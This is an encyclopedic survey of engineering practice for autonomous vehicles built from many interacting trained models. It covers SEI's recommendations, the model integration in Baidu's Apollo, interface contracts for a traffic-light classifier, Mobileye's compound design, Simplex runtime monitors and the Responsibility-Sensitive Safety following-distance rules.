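# Engineering practices for safety-critical AI systems with many interacting learned components

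## What these systems are and which practices have been proposed

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage. Standard examples are heart pacemakers, aircraft flight controls and nuclear plants. Knight's 2002 conference paper *Safety Critical Systems* argued that the category should also include the computers behind the 911 emergency line, because a long outage would certainly injure or kill someone. The label determines which standards apply to a design, as IEEE's *Safety Critical* explains, and places special demands on the evidence of reliability that makers must produce before deployment.

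Self-driving cars clearly fit the definition. Many also depend on a large number of trained models that feed one another, so safety engineers lose the assurance, which they have long relied on, that one system's failure cannot affect another. Knight pointed out that this assurance makes analysis much easier, and he expected it to weaken as designers packed more functions onto shared hardware. He also described the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter, which crashed because part of the ground software used the wrong units. He thought the lesson was that nobody had checked an assumption one group of engineers made about another group's work, and that it had little to do with units. Such failures predate machine learning, but machine learning makes the assumptions behind them harder to see.

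### Learned components and ordinary code

A learned component, or model, is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. Peldszus, Knopp and colleagues describe the usual procedure in *Towards ML-Integration and Training Patterns for AI-Enabled Systems*. A training algorithm runs the current version of the model on a batch of examples, measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers (the loss), adjusts the model to reduce the loss, and repeats until the error is acceptably low. Engineers can read the training code, but the trained model is a black box, unlike ordinary code, where a programmer writes rules that others can read. There is usually no written specification to compare the model with either. Peldszus and colleagues add that a model in use will probably receive inputs that nobody considered during training.

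Peldszus and colleagues use the running example of a small racing car, built for a student competition, that follows a track marked by yellow and blue cones. One model finds cones in camera images, and another finds them in scans from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Sensor fusion then merges the two results into a list of cone positions and colours. Developers usually train the models separately, each on its own labelled data and towards its own best score. Peldszus and colleagues note that the merged output may not be good enough to drive by, even if both models perform optimally in isolation.

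Full-size vehicles have the same structure with more parts. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle in place of a human driver. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides a typical system into four modules: sensing, which collects data from cameras, radar, lidar and satellite positioning; perception, which estimates the vehicle's position and identifies what surrounds it; planning, which predicts how other road users will move and chooses a path; and control, which turns the path into steering and braking. Perception and prediction rely heavily on trained models. When one model's output is another's input, the first model is upstream and the second is downstream. Some designs instead combine perception, planning and control into one end-to-end module.

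The level of automation determines how much depends on these modules. Tang and colleagues use the standard scale from SAE, an engineering society. At levels 0 to 2, a human driver stays responsible. At level 3, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over. A level 4 system must handle its own failures, but only within its operating domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its makers designed it for. Level 5 has no such restriction. A driverless taxi in a particular city is a level 4 system, and no one in the car can correct a mistake in time.

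### The eleven practices of 2019

In 2019, Horneman, Mellinger and Ozkaya of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, published *AI Engineering*, a short list of recommendations for building AI systems. They wrote it for decision makers in the US Department of Defense and did not discuss cars. Their premise is that an AI system is still a software system, so the established principles of software engineering apply, but some familiar concerns become more serious. Engineers have to design for uncertainty in the components, the data and the output. Data and models may change very often while the rest of the system stays the same. Data takes more resources to manage, and verification has to deal with ambiguity and more opportunities for attack. Slides from the Software Engineering Institute (2021) repeat the point that architectural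 work has to begin early and continue, because software, data and models interact.

Four of the eleven practices bear directly on systems with many interacting models.

Practice 9 calls for loose coupling, so that engineers can change or replace one component with little effect on the others. Horneman and colleagues recommend this because they consider data and model changes "ruthless and inevitable". They observe that the boundaries between components break down faster in AI systems than in traditional ones. They attribute this to entangled data, which makes one component depend on the particular outputs and errors of another, often without anyone planning it. A change in one place can then alter functions, expected outputs and even the supporting infrastructure elsewhere.

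Practice 5 asks for closely integrated monitoring and mitigation. A monitor checks inputs, outputs or system state during operation, and mitigation limits harm once the monitor has found a fault, for instance by slowing or stopping the vehicle. Horneman and colleagues give security as the reason, because poor understanding of how complex models work and depend on data gives attackers new ways in, on top of the usual weaknesses of hardware and software. They therefore recommend evaluation and validation that continue for as long as attacks and defences develop. Applying the practice to road safety extends it somewhat, since a monitor in a car must also catch mistakes that no attacker has caused.

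Under practice 6, engineers define checkpoints, which are saved records of data, model version and decision. Horneman and colleagues list three uses for them, which are recovering a system, tracing what it did and justifying its decisions. They argue that input data, training data and models depend on one another so closely that a change to any of them can quickly, and sometimes subtly, affect the others. How much to save depends on how often the models change. If a team replaces its models periodically, a log of which version ran in which period may be enough. If the models change frequently or continually, the team has to decide how to link each input to the exact model that evaluated it, and how long to keep the record.

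Practice 7 concerns continual validation. Developers should capture human feedback on the system's output, automatically where they can, and use it to retrain the models. They should also watch for early signs of trouble, such as slower responses or falling accuracy. Horneman and colleagues say people must stay involved in this process to make practical and ethical judgements that nobody can code, and to notice tampering or misuse. Designers should also allow for automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

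The other seven practices are to confirm that the problem needs AI, include subject experts and data specialists, take data seriously, choose algorithms by need rather than popularity, design for ambiguous output, set aside resources for constant change, and treat ethics as a matter of both design and policy.

The list is advice from experienced engineers, supported by reasons but not measurements. The argument for loose coupling also implies that it will be hard to achieve, because clean boundaries in the code do not separate models that are entangled through their data. The practices are also in tension with each other. Every retraining under practice 7 is the kind of change that practices 6 and 9 are meant to contain, so a team that validates and retrains often needs better records and firmer boundaries than a team that leaves its models alone.

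### Baidu's Apollo in 2020

In *A First Look at the Integration of Machine Learning Models*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2020) made it clearer how entangled a real system can be by analyzing Apollo 5.0, the open-source driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. They searched about 620,000 lines of code for model files, worked out by hand what each model did, and traced the data passed between them. Apollo's developers confirmed many of the results.

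Peng and colleagues found 28 models in Apollo, which fall into four groups. The first finds traffic lights and identifies their colour, the second finds lane lines, the third detects obstacles such as cars, cyclists and pedestrians from camera and lidar data, and the fourth predicts where those obstacles will move. Not all 28 run at once. For example, Apollo had four alternative models for detecting obstacles in camera images, and a developer picked one in a configuration file. Peng and colleagues considered this hazardous because the alternatives become outdated at different rates, and a developer might select one that has had less training, with possibly fatal results.

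The path of a single traffic-light image shows how models and hand-written code alternate:

1. Apollo looks up its position on a high-definition map, a detailed digital record of lanes, signs and signals. If the map shows a traffic light nearby, the camera image goes on to the next step.
2. A detection model marks the places in the image where it finds a light. Each mark is a rectangle, called a bounding box, with a score for how likely it is to contain a light.
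3. Ordinary code cleans up the boxes. It throws out impossible ones, such as boxes with a negative area, and where two boxes overlap by 60% or more it drops one as a probable duplicate.
4. One of three recognition models, chosen by the shape of the signal (horizontal, vertical or square), gives a probability for each colour. The highest probability wins, but if none exceeds 0.5 the code records the colour as unknown.
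5. A tracker, which is rule-based code with no learning in it, compares the answer with the previous moments. It applies rules such as "yellow does not turn green in the next moment", and when the colour is unknown it can fall back on the one that Apollo saw steadily just before.

The tracker is a sensible but limited safeguard. It fills gaps and rejects impossible sequences, but a red light that the recognition model confidently misreads as green would not break the rule about yellow, since lights do change from red to green. The first step matters even more because, in this design, a light missing from the map would never reach the detection model, however good that model was.

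Peng and colleagues distinguished three ways in which models feed one another. In the simplest, all of one model's output goes only to one other model, as when traffic-light detection passes its boxes to recognition. In the second, one model's output corrects another's. Apollo uses detected lane lines to calibrate the camera, then uses that calibration to adjust the positions of obstacles found by a different model. An error in lane detection can therefore shift the apparent position of a car, and inspecting the obstacle model alone would not reveal why. In the third, several outputs are combined as input to another model. For example, to predict a vehicle's path in a lane, Apollo combines the vehicle's recent movements, from obstacle perception, with the lane's shape, from lane perception.

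The code between the models carries messages, filters results, selects models and combines their outputs. Besides the common-sense filters, Peng and colleagues catalogued thresholds that determine which results are used. The default confidence level was 0.95 for one of the lane models, 0.4 for obstacles in camera images and 0.1 for groups of lidar points, and users could change most of these settings. The prediction component had ten evaluators, and the code selected among them according to the situation, such as a vehicle cruising in its lane or approaching a junction. Other code fuses camera, lidar and radar results using classical methods such as the Kalman filter, which estimates an object's position and speed from a series of noisy measurements.

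All this code is written to suit the behavior of the models it surrounds. If engineers retrain a recognition model and its probabilities shift, a threshold of 0.5 that once worked may discard good answers or admit bad ones. Peng and colleagues concluded that code and models have to evolve together, and that developers who update only the models risk introducing bugs. They also observed that most research at the time tested driving models individually, which would miss such faults.

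Apollo's developers ran an automated test suite on every new build, but these tests were not sufficient. Peng and colleagues measured how much of the code the suite exercised.

| Measure of test coverage, Apollo 5.0 | Share exercised |
|---|---|
| Branches (each outcome of an if-then choice) | 13.3% |
| Lines of code | 21.5% |
| Functions | 33.9% |

These numbers cover only the code; the developers trained and tested the models by other means. Peng and colleagues thought low coverage understandable in a system still under development. Perception had higher coverage than the other components because the developers had put extra effort into it, since so much downstream depends on it. But the filters, thresholds and selection rules are also code, and they run constantly. When Peng and colleagues replayed ten seconds of recorded driving, about a third of the methods (small units of code) in the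 perception and prediction components ran at least once, and each of those ran almost 2,000 times on average.

Apollo used its map to find traffic lights, remove buildings from lidar scans and predict movements near junctions. An outdated map could therefore cause errors in several models at once, and Peng and colleagues called the map a possible single point of failure. They inferred this from the design and did not test it, for instance by feeding Apollo a faulty map.

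All of these findings describe one version of one system in 2020, and its counts of models and tests are no guide to the cars now on the road. Version 9.0 was still modular. *Moving Forward* (2024), a review of driving software and hardware, lists separate models for locating traffic lights, recognising their colour, and handling lanes, obstacles and prediction. Gabriella (2024), in *Baidu launches Apollo Open Platform 10.0 to advance autonomous driving development*, described version 10.0, launched that December, as designed around a foundation model for driving. Lucia (2026), in *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis*, reported that by November 2026 the company's taxi service, Apollo Go, ran entirely without drivers in mainland China and had logged more than 23 million rides and 240 million driverless kilometres across its markets. Baidu was also preparing to deploy end-to-end models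 at scale. Its chief architect for driving, Liang Wang, presented a simulated world as a way to catch these models' less predictable faults before deployment, though each new version of a model still needed more than 700,000 kilometres of road tests on average.

### How common such designs are outside driving

Apollo might be an extreme case. In *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems*, Sens, Knopp and colleagues (2024) studied 2,928 open-source GitHub projects, all written mainly in Python, with at least 5,000 lines of code and some popularity among users. No program could reliably detect how models interact, so to study this they took a random sample of 160 projects, selected the 26 that were finished applications using machine learning for a real task, and read the code of each by hand for up to two hours.

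Of those 26 applications, 23 used more than one model, and half used more than five. The largest, a chatbot, had 18. In 15 applications the models were alternatives for the same task, and the user or the program chose between them. Seven had models for unrelated functions. Seven ran models in sequence, as in a household robot whose perception model passes the obstacles it finds to a navigation model, and two combined the results of several models. Some applications fit more than one of these categories, so at most nine of the 26 had the kind of dependency between models that makes Apollo difficult. An earlier study by Nahar and colleagues, which Sens and colleagues cite, similarly found that 60% of its systems had several models and 23% had models that interacted. A sample of 26 supports only rough conclusions, and these figures exclude companies' private code.

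Where models did interact, Sens and colleagues found no systematic method for joining them. Developers improvised, and one program for detecting falls chose its model through a chain of 19 if-statements. Only a third of the 2,928 projects contained any unit tests, which are small automatic checks of one piece of code. In those that did, the tests directly called a median of 6% of the functions. The figure for Apollo, which unlike most of these projects could injure people, was 33.9%, but the two aren't directly comparable because Peng and colleagues counted every function that ran during a test, including those called by other functions.

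### Four views of what makes such systems safe

Engineers disagree about how to make these systems safer. Some would keep the models separate and give each a clear interface, so that a team can test, inspect or replace one without disturbing the rest. Others expect every model to fail eventually and rely on independent monitors that hand control to a simpler fallback, such as a controlled stop. A third group thinks the boundaries between separately trained models introduce errors, and would train the whole path from sensors to driving plan together. Some safety analysts also examine the operators, the company and the road, because people can be harmed even when every component works as designed.

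## The case for separate, replaceable components

Engineers who want to keep models separate rely on an old argument from software design. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) asked how programmers should divide a large program into modules. He expected a good division to have three benefits: separate groups could write modules with little consultation, a team could change one module drastically without touching the others, and people could understand the system by studying one module at a time.

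Parnas compared two designs for a small program that makes an index. The program takes lines of text, produces every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. The obvious design has one module for each step: reading, rotating, sorting and printing. These modules all work directly on the same stored text, so the code in each depends on how the text is stored in memory. Changing the storage format means changing every module. Parnas's alternative adds a module that only stores lines. The other modules get characters from it through a few fixed functions, so the same change affects only the storage module.

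Under the principle Parnas called information hiding, engineers first list the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, then design each module to hide one of them. The interface, meaning everything that other modules may rely on, should reveal as little as possible. Parnas criticised his own design for revealing too much. He had specified the order in which the program produced the rotations, which the other modules did not need, and this ruled out a later version that produced them in alphabetical order from the start.

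Teams often retrain and replace models, so a trained model is an obvious thing to hide behind an interface. If the planner receives only a list of objects with their positions and speeds, engineers can swap one object detector for another without rewriting the planner. However, Parnas also warned that it is almost always a mistake to start from a flowchart and turn each step into a module, and the usual division of a driving system into sensing, perception, planning and control is such a flowchart. This division hides some decisions, such as which sensor found an object, but it also fixes early in the design what information perception can pass to planning. If the list has no field for where a pedestrian is looking, the planner cannot use that information.

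*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) uses a program that computes taxes to show the benefits of separate components in the ideal case. One module works out a person's income, another the deductions, and a third writes the tax return. Each has a specification that determines the right answer for any input, so a tester can check the deductions module by itself. If a return is wrong, engineers can check whether each module's output was right for the input it received. If the deductions are wrong only because the income was wrong, the fault lies in the income module. Fixing that fault may expose another bug it had masked, but never makes the program less correct. These benefits matter even more in a car, because a team that has replaced one model would like to avoid retesting the whole vehicle, and after a crash investigators need to find out which part failed.

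### Models without specifications

Kästner and colleagues contrast the tax program with an image-captioning system from earlier research. The captioning system also has three parts with tidy interfaces. A detector looks for 1,000 kinds of object and gives each a confidence score, a language model turns the detected words into 500 candidate sentences, and a ranking model compares those sentences with the image and picks one.

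For one image, the system produced the caption "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although the image contained no blender. The detector had reported one with low confidence, the language model had used it in an odd sentence that came 108th among its 500, and the ranking model chose that sentence anyway. All three models contributed to the mistake, and engineers with money to improve only one of them would not know which to choose. Kästner and colleagues add that correcting one model can even make the captions worse.

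They attribute the problem to missing specifications. People use machine learning when they cannot write down rules for the right answer, so they judge a model by how often it is right on a sample of examples. These scores don't determine how often several models will all be right. Two models that are each 95% accurate may both be right on 90% of images if they fail on different ones, or on 95% if they fail on the same ones.

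Kästner and colleagues reply that ordinary software has rarely had full specifications either. Most code libraries come with informal descriptions, and parts that work well separately often clash. In telephone networks, call forwarding and call waiting were both triggered by a call to a busy line. On a WordPress site, one plug-in may turn ":]" into a smiley and break the "[:weather:]" tag that another plug-in uses. Engineers divided their systems anyway, because nobody can keep a whole complex system in mind. To cope, they test the assembled system as well as its parts, let components affect one another only through a few controlled channels, and choose a default rule for conflicts in advance. For example, if cruise control, emergency braking and the map all give different speeds, a car can use the lowest.

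This is a good answer to the objection that weak specifications make division pointless. It is less reassuring about safety, because many of the successes Kästner and colleagues mention, such as browser and WordPress plug-ins, are in software where unexpected behavior does little harm. Their rule for speeds can also be dangerous, since a car that brakes hard on a motorway because one component wrongly signalled a stop may be hit from behind. They also concede that learning algorithms do not share people's limits, so dividing a learned system is optional. But people still have to test and repair the system, and the old reasons for dividing it still apply to them.

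### "Changing anything changes everything"

Missing specifications are harder to live with because a change to one model often has effects outside that model. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues described several ways this happens, based on their experience as engineers maintaining live systems at Google. They summed up the difficulty as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

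The most basic reason to keep components separate is that when the values of one input to a model change, retraining can alter how much weight the model gives to all the others. Suppose a model predicts whether a pedestrian will cross the road from the person's distance, speed and head direction. If a better camera makes head direction more reliable, the retrained model may give speed less weight. It may then misjudge pedestrians whom the old model got right, even though speed is measured the same way as before. Sculley and colleagues argue that changing the learning settings or the selection of training data can also have such side effects.

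A correction cascade starts when a team needs a model for a problem slightly different from one it already has a model for. As a shortcut, the team trains a small second model to correct the first one's output. Other teams may then add further corrections. Each layer depends on the errors of the layer below, and eventually the whole system gets worse when any single model is improved. Sculley and colleagues advise teaching the original model to distinguish the different cases, or accepting the extra work of building a separate model.

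Another problem is undeclared consumers. If a team writes its model's predictions to a log, another team may start using them without telling anyone. The first team then cannot know what a change will break. Access restrictions help, because engineers under deadline pressure will otherwise use the most convenient signal.

Even correcting a model's errors can harm the system. If an upstream model's output has a consistent error, a downstream model trained on it has probably learned to compensate, and an unannounced fix to the first model will make the second less accurate. Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the old version until engineers have checked the new one, though the copy may become outdated and somebody has to maintain both versions.

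*Hidden Technical Debt* does not report how often any of this happens, but Bosch, Olsson and Crnkovic (2020) drew a similar conclusion from 16 case studies in *Engineering AI Systems*. They noted that when companies feed one model's output into the next, the combination may produce faults that are harder to trace to any one model.

Supporters of loose coupling see these problems as a reason for firmer boundaries. Ozkaya (2021), in *Overcoming Software Architecture Challenges for ML-Enabled Systems*, recommends separating routine changes from those that spread through shared data, and keeping a record that links each deployed model to its training data, settings and test results. These measures can address undeclared consumers and silent updates, which are largely organisational failures. They can't separate the inputs within a model, because the model learns by combining them.

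### Assumptions that teams do not share

Many boundaries between components also fail because people do not pass on what they know. Usually data scientists train a model, software engineers build it into a product and operations staff run it, each group with its own methods and vocabulary. For *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems*, Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya (2021) interviewed 20 practitioners for SEI about mismatches, or problems caused by wrong assumptions about part of a system. They collected 140 mismatches and traced them to 232 pieces of information that nobody had communicated.

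The trained model accounted for 36% of the missing information, the computing environment in which it ran for 16%, and its task and purpose for 15%. Of the gaps concerning the model, test cases and specifications were the most common, at 17% each, followed by known limitations and guidance on interpreting the output, at 14% each. One software engineer had never managed to get the data scientists to describe their components or suggest reasonable tests. Others received test data but found it inadequate because it gave exact expected values, when testing a model requires an acceptable range, and left out faulty inputs and inputs unlike the training data.

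Lewis and colleagues also asked 31 practitioners, 15 of them interviewees, to rate how important it was to share each kind of information. The practitioners rated the version of the training data least important, which surprised the researchers because anyone diagnosing or retraining a model would seem to need it.

The study is a useful guide to what teams should write down. It cannot show how many failures better documentation would prevent, because Lewis and colleagues deliberately counted only problems that shared information would have solved. They also interviewed their own contacts, most of whom were data scientists.

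SEI turned the results into seven machine-readable forms, which Ozkaya (2021) lists in *What is Really Different in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems?*. They cover the task, the raw data, the training data, the trained model, the development environment, the production environment, and the production data. Software can check some of the entries. In an example from Lewis and colleagues, a tool uses a standard statistical test to detect when production data has diverged from the recorded distribution of the training data.

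### A contract for a traffic-light classifier

An interface contract is a written statement of what a component accepts, what it delivers and under which conditions. For ordinary code, it mostly covers data formats, units and timing. A contract for a model also has to cover the operating domain and the errors that other components must tolerate. It can require calibrated uncertainty, meaning that about 90% of the answers to which the model assigns a probability of 0.9 are right. It can also set a separate error limit for each subgroup of cases, so that a model that does well on sunny days but badly on wet nights does not pass on its average.

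Suppose a team wants to be able to replace the model that recognises the colour of a traffic light. The contract might look like this, with invented numbers.

| Clause | Requirement | Problem it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Colour image of one signal, 64 by 64 pixels, with the time of exposure | A new camera delivers a different format |
| Output | Probabilities for red, yellow, green and unknown that add up to 1, with the model's version number | Other code treats a raw score as a probability |
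| Timing | Ten answers a second, each within 50 milliseconds of exposure | The planner acts on an outdated colour |
| Operating domain | Horizontal and vertical signals up to 80 metres away, by day or night, in dry or wet weather but not snow | Engineers use the model in a city with unfamiliar signals |
| Calibration | When the model gives a colour a probability of 0.9, that colour is correct in 88% to 92% of images | A threshold stops working after retraining |
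| Error rate | Red reported as green in at most 1 image in 10,000, for every combination of signal shape, day or night, and dry or wet | A good average hides a weak subgroup |
| Repeated errors | Red reported as green in three consecutive images on at most 1 approach in 100,000 | The car sees a steady green at a red light |

The calibration clause would help with the fixed thresholds that Peng and colleagues found in Apollo, because a probability of 0.5 would mean roughly the same thing from one model to the next.

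The clause on repeated errors is necessary because an average error rate doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Over 10,000 approaches to red lights, with 100 images each, the error-rate clause would allow 100 wrong images out of a million. A tracker that compares successive images could discard all of them if each came from a different approach, but if all 100 came from the same approach, the car could drive through the red light.

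Checking the contract takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that an error rate is below 1 in 10,000, a team needs about 30,000 independent images without a single error. The contract has eight subgroups, so the team needs about 240,000 images in total, and images from the same approach are too similar to count as independent. Checking the clause on repeated errors would take about 300,000 approaches without a failure. But the team can do much of this testing with recorded images, without driving the whole car again for every new model.

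Other components must depend on nothing about the classifier except what the contract lists, but the team cannot put this important condition into a form anyone could check. If the downstream component is ordinary code, an engineer can read it to find out what it depends on, but a downstream model may have learned to use any regularity in its input. Suppose the old classifier became less confident whenever a lorry partly hid the signal, and a model that controls braking learned to slow down when confidence fell. A new classifier that recognises partly hidden lights better could meet every clause, and the car would no longer slow down behind lorries. The team could add a clause about this, but only after somebody had noticed the dependence. Parnas's advice to reveal little would reduce the risk, but hiding the probabilities altogether would leave the planner unable to drive more cautiously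 when the colour is in doubt.

A contract can catch many faults before a new model goes into the car, and investigators can compare the model with the contract after an accident. Engineers still need to test the assembled system.

### Mobileye's compound system

Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, has published a detailed case for what it calls a compound AI system, in which trained models and hand-written modules each have a defined role and interface. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, and chief technology officer, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, have a commercial interest in this approach, but they support their position with mathematics that others can examine.

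Their earliest argument is about data. In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) considered how many examples a team needs to show that a system's probability of failure is below some very small number ε. Testing the system as a whole takes on the order of 1/ε examples, because with far fewer the team would probably see no failures even if the system was not good enough. If ε is one in a billion, the team needs about a billion examples.

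Dividing the system can reduce this number. Suppose that the car hits another vehicle only if the vehicle is in a dangerous position, such as directly ahead, and the detector also misses it. The probability of both is

P(dangerous and missed) = P(dangerous) × P(missed, given dangerous).

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that the detector is no more likely to miss a vehicle in a dangerous position than any other vehicle, since dangerous vehicles are close and easy to see. The probability that a vehicle is both dangerous and missed is then at most P(dangerous) × P(missed), and the team can estimate each factor from a manageable sample. More layers reduce the bound further. If a failure requires three separate errors, each with a probability of one in a million, and each earlier error raises the probability of later ones by no more than 10%, the combined probability is at most about 1.3 in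 a billion billion.

The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. An overturned lorry across the road is dangerous partly because it looks so unusual, which also makes a detector more likely to miss it. The bound for the whole car also includes the probability that the car fails even though every module works properly. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume this probability is close to zero and give a sudden tyre explosion as an example of such a failure. But it also has to cover every harmful interaction between working components, which are the failures Sculley and colleagues warned about.

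A second argument for separate components is that they give engineers and regulators more control. In *Are we on the edge of a "ChatGPT moment" for autonomous driving?*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023) wrote that engineers must be able to fix a reproducible mistake immediately without making the rest of the system worse. They also wrote that regulators should have a say in how a car balances safety against usefulness, such as how fast it passes parked cars when a child might run out. They thought both would be very hard with a single large network.

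In *Autonomous decisions* (May 2024), Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz acknowledged the main drawback of their approach. A system that first describes its surroundings and then plans from that description loses whatever the description leaves out, however much data it receives. They accepted this error, which statisticians call bias, because the structure lets each part learn from far less data. They also doubted that data alone could make a single network safe enough. Mobileye's target with carmakers was ten million hours of driving between critical failures, while public data on Tesla's software at the time suggested about ten hours.

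Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz illustrated the difficulty with a fleet of a million cars that each drive an hour a day and fail once in a million hours, from 1,000 equally rare causes. To reach the target, engineers would have to find and fix about 900 of those causes, which they estimated would take around three years. That estimate assumes one new failure every day, but failures become rarer as engineers fix their causes, so with the same numbers it would take more than six years. They admitted that nobody knows the real distribution of rare failures, which could be better or worse than the one in their example.

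They also disputed that a single network eliminates hand-written code. Human drivers often roll through stop signs, for example, so someone has to remove recordings of this from the training data. Mistakes in that selection may be harder to find than bugs in the car's own software.

The case for separate components also applies to sensors. In an undated presentation, *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz compare two ways of combining camera, radar and lidar. One is to train a separate system for each sensor and take a majority vote. If each system fails once in a thousand hours, the vote will be wrong only about three times in a million hours, but the argument depends on the failures being independent. The other is to train a single network on all three sensors at once. In a simplified mathematical model, they show that such a network can remain stuck at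 the single-sensor error rate for a very long time, because it learns to rely on the easy sensors and neglects the difficult one.

Mobileye has less evidence from driverless service of its own. In 2024, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz instead pointed to Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, as evidence that an engineered system could be safe enough. Popa (2026), in *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027*, reported that Mobileye would start its own service in a single US city.

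The word "compound" now also covers designs whose components are much less separate. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) still says that engineers can develop perception, planning and control independently, but it describes the architecture as a blend of end-to-end learning and purpose-built algorithms. General Motors' design is even less separate. Agarwal (2026), in an article also called *Compound AI*, writes that modular systems need little data and are easy to validate, but cope poorly with new places and rare situations. GM therefore trains a shared core on the driving path as a whole, while separate outputs show engineers which objects and lanes it has detected, and fixed rules check the path. Engineers can still inspect and test those outputs, but retraining the core can change all of them at once, so GM has given up much of the ability to replace one part without affecting the rest.

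## The case for independent monitors and fallbacks

General Motors' fixed rules for checking the planned path suggest another way to make a car safe. Engineers who favour this approach doubt that anyone can verify a large trained model, so they limit what the model may do and focus on proving that the limits hold.

The need for independent monitors and fallbacks is older than machine learning. The best-known solution is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, and other researchers developed in the 1990s. Sha set out the general idea in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". His later summary, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), begins with a pump that lets a patient release more morphine after surgery by pressing a button. Nobody can verify the patient's behavior, and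 too much morphine can kill, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. Similarly, an aircraft's flight guidance system is too complex to certify to the highest safety level, but it steers an autopilot that meets that level, and the combination has to meet it too.

### The Simplex architecture

Sha explains the idea with two sorting programs. One is fast but too complex to verify, while the other, bubble sort, is slow but provably correct. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items on a list, but not add, delete or alter any. It then checks that the items are in order, which is much easier than sorting them. If the fast program misses its time limit or gets the order wrong, the system uses bubble sort instead. The final list is always correct, however the fast program works.

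Driving is harder than sorting, because nobody can check at the moment of decision whether a steering command is the right one. Simplex gets round this by asking only whether the system could still recover after the command:

1. The capable controller, which may be a trained model, proposes a command. Nobody has verified this controller.
2. The monitor works out what state the command would lead to.
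3. If the verified controller could still recover from that state, the command goes ahead, even if it looks odd.
4. If not, the monitor rejects the command and the verified controller takes over. This controller may be slow or clumsy, but it is simple enough for engineers to prove that it keeps the system safe.

The monitor therefore needs a description of the states from which the system can recover. Engineers often use a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the system is from a steady state and falls whenever the verified controller is running. If its value is below a set limit when that controller takes over, it will stay below the limit. Rushby's *Certification for Adaptive Controls* compares this limit to a guardrail.

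The monitor must switch to the fallback early enough to allow for the delay before braking starts. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary lorry, and its fallback is to brake at 5 m/s², which would stop it in 40 metres. If the monitor and brakes together take 0.4 seconds to respond, and the planner accelerates the car at 2 m/s² during that time, the car covers another 8 metres and reaches 20.8 m/s before it starts to slow. It then needs about 51 metres in all. Even if the fallback worked exactly as its designers had proved, triggering it only when the lorry was 40 metres away would result in a collision at almost 11 m/s.

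Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

Engineers using Simplex still have to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the monitor or the simple controller, that both always run on time, and that the simple controller works under every fault the design allows for. These are much smaller tasks than verifying a neural network. The architecture remains current. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026) sets out a research agenda for vehicles and robots that use large language and vision models, with a Simplex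 layer as the safeguard during operation.

### A minimum following distance

For a car in traffic, whether recovery is possible also depends on what other drivers do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Mobileye developed. The rules turn common-sense principles, such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly, into formulas. One formula gives the minimum distance between a car and the vehicle in front. In simplified notation, it is

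d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / (2b) − u² / (2B),

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols are:

- d, the minimum safe distance
- v, the speed of the rear car
- u, the speed of the front car
- t, the rear car's response time
- a, the most the rear car might accelerate during that time
- b, the least it will brake afterwards
- B, the most the front car might brake

The formula assumes the worst case within these limits. The front car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car speeds up until it responds and then brakes only gently. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 5 m/s² and B is 8 m/s².

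| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| vt | Distance the rear car covers at its original speed before it responds | 20 × 0.5 = 10 m |
| ½at² | Extra distance from accelerating during that time | ½ × 2 × 0.25 = 0.25 m |
| (v + at)² / (2b) | Distance it then needs to stop from 21 m/s | 441 / 10 = 44.1 m |
| u² / (2B) | Distance the front car covers while stopping | 400 / 16 = 25 m |

The safe distance is 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25 = 29.35 metres.

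When the gap becomes too small, the rules allow the rear car to accelerate at no more than a during the response time, then require it to brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stationary car must not set off while the gap is too small. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following these rules never hits the one in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. The gap must become unsafe before a collision can happen, and at that moment the formula still leaves enough room to stop. The same reasoning applies after each recovery, so the proof covers the whole journey. A car can also apply the rules to each nearby vehicle separately and obey the strictest limit. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the rules for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other, where both have to brake.

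These rules suit a monitor well because they don't depend on how the planner reaches its decisions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues contrast this approach with proving safety by miles driven, which would take about 30 billion miles for a target of one death per billion hours and would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

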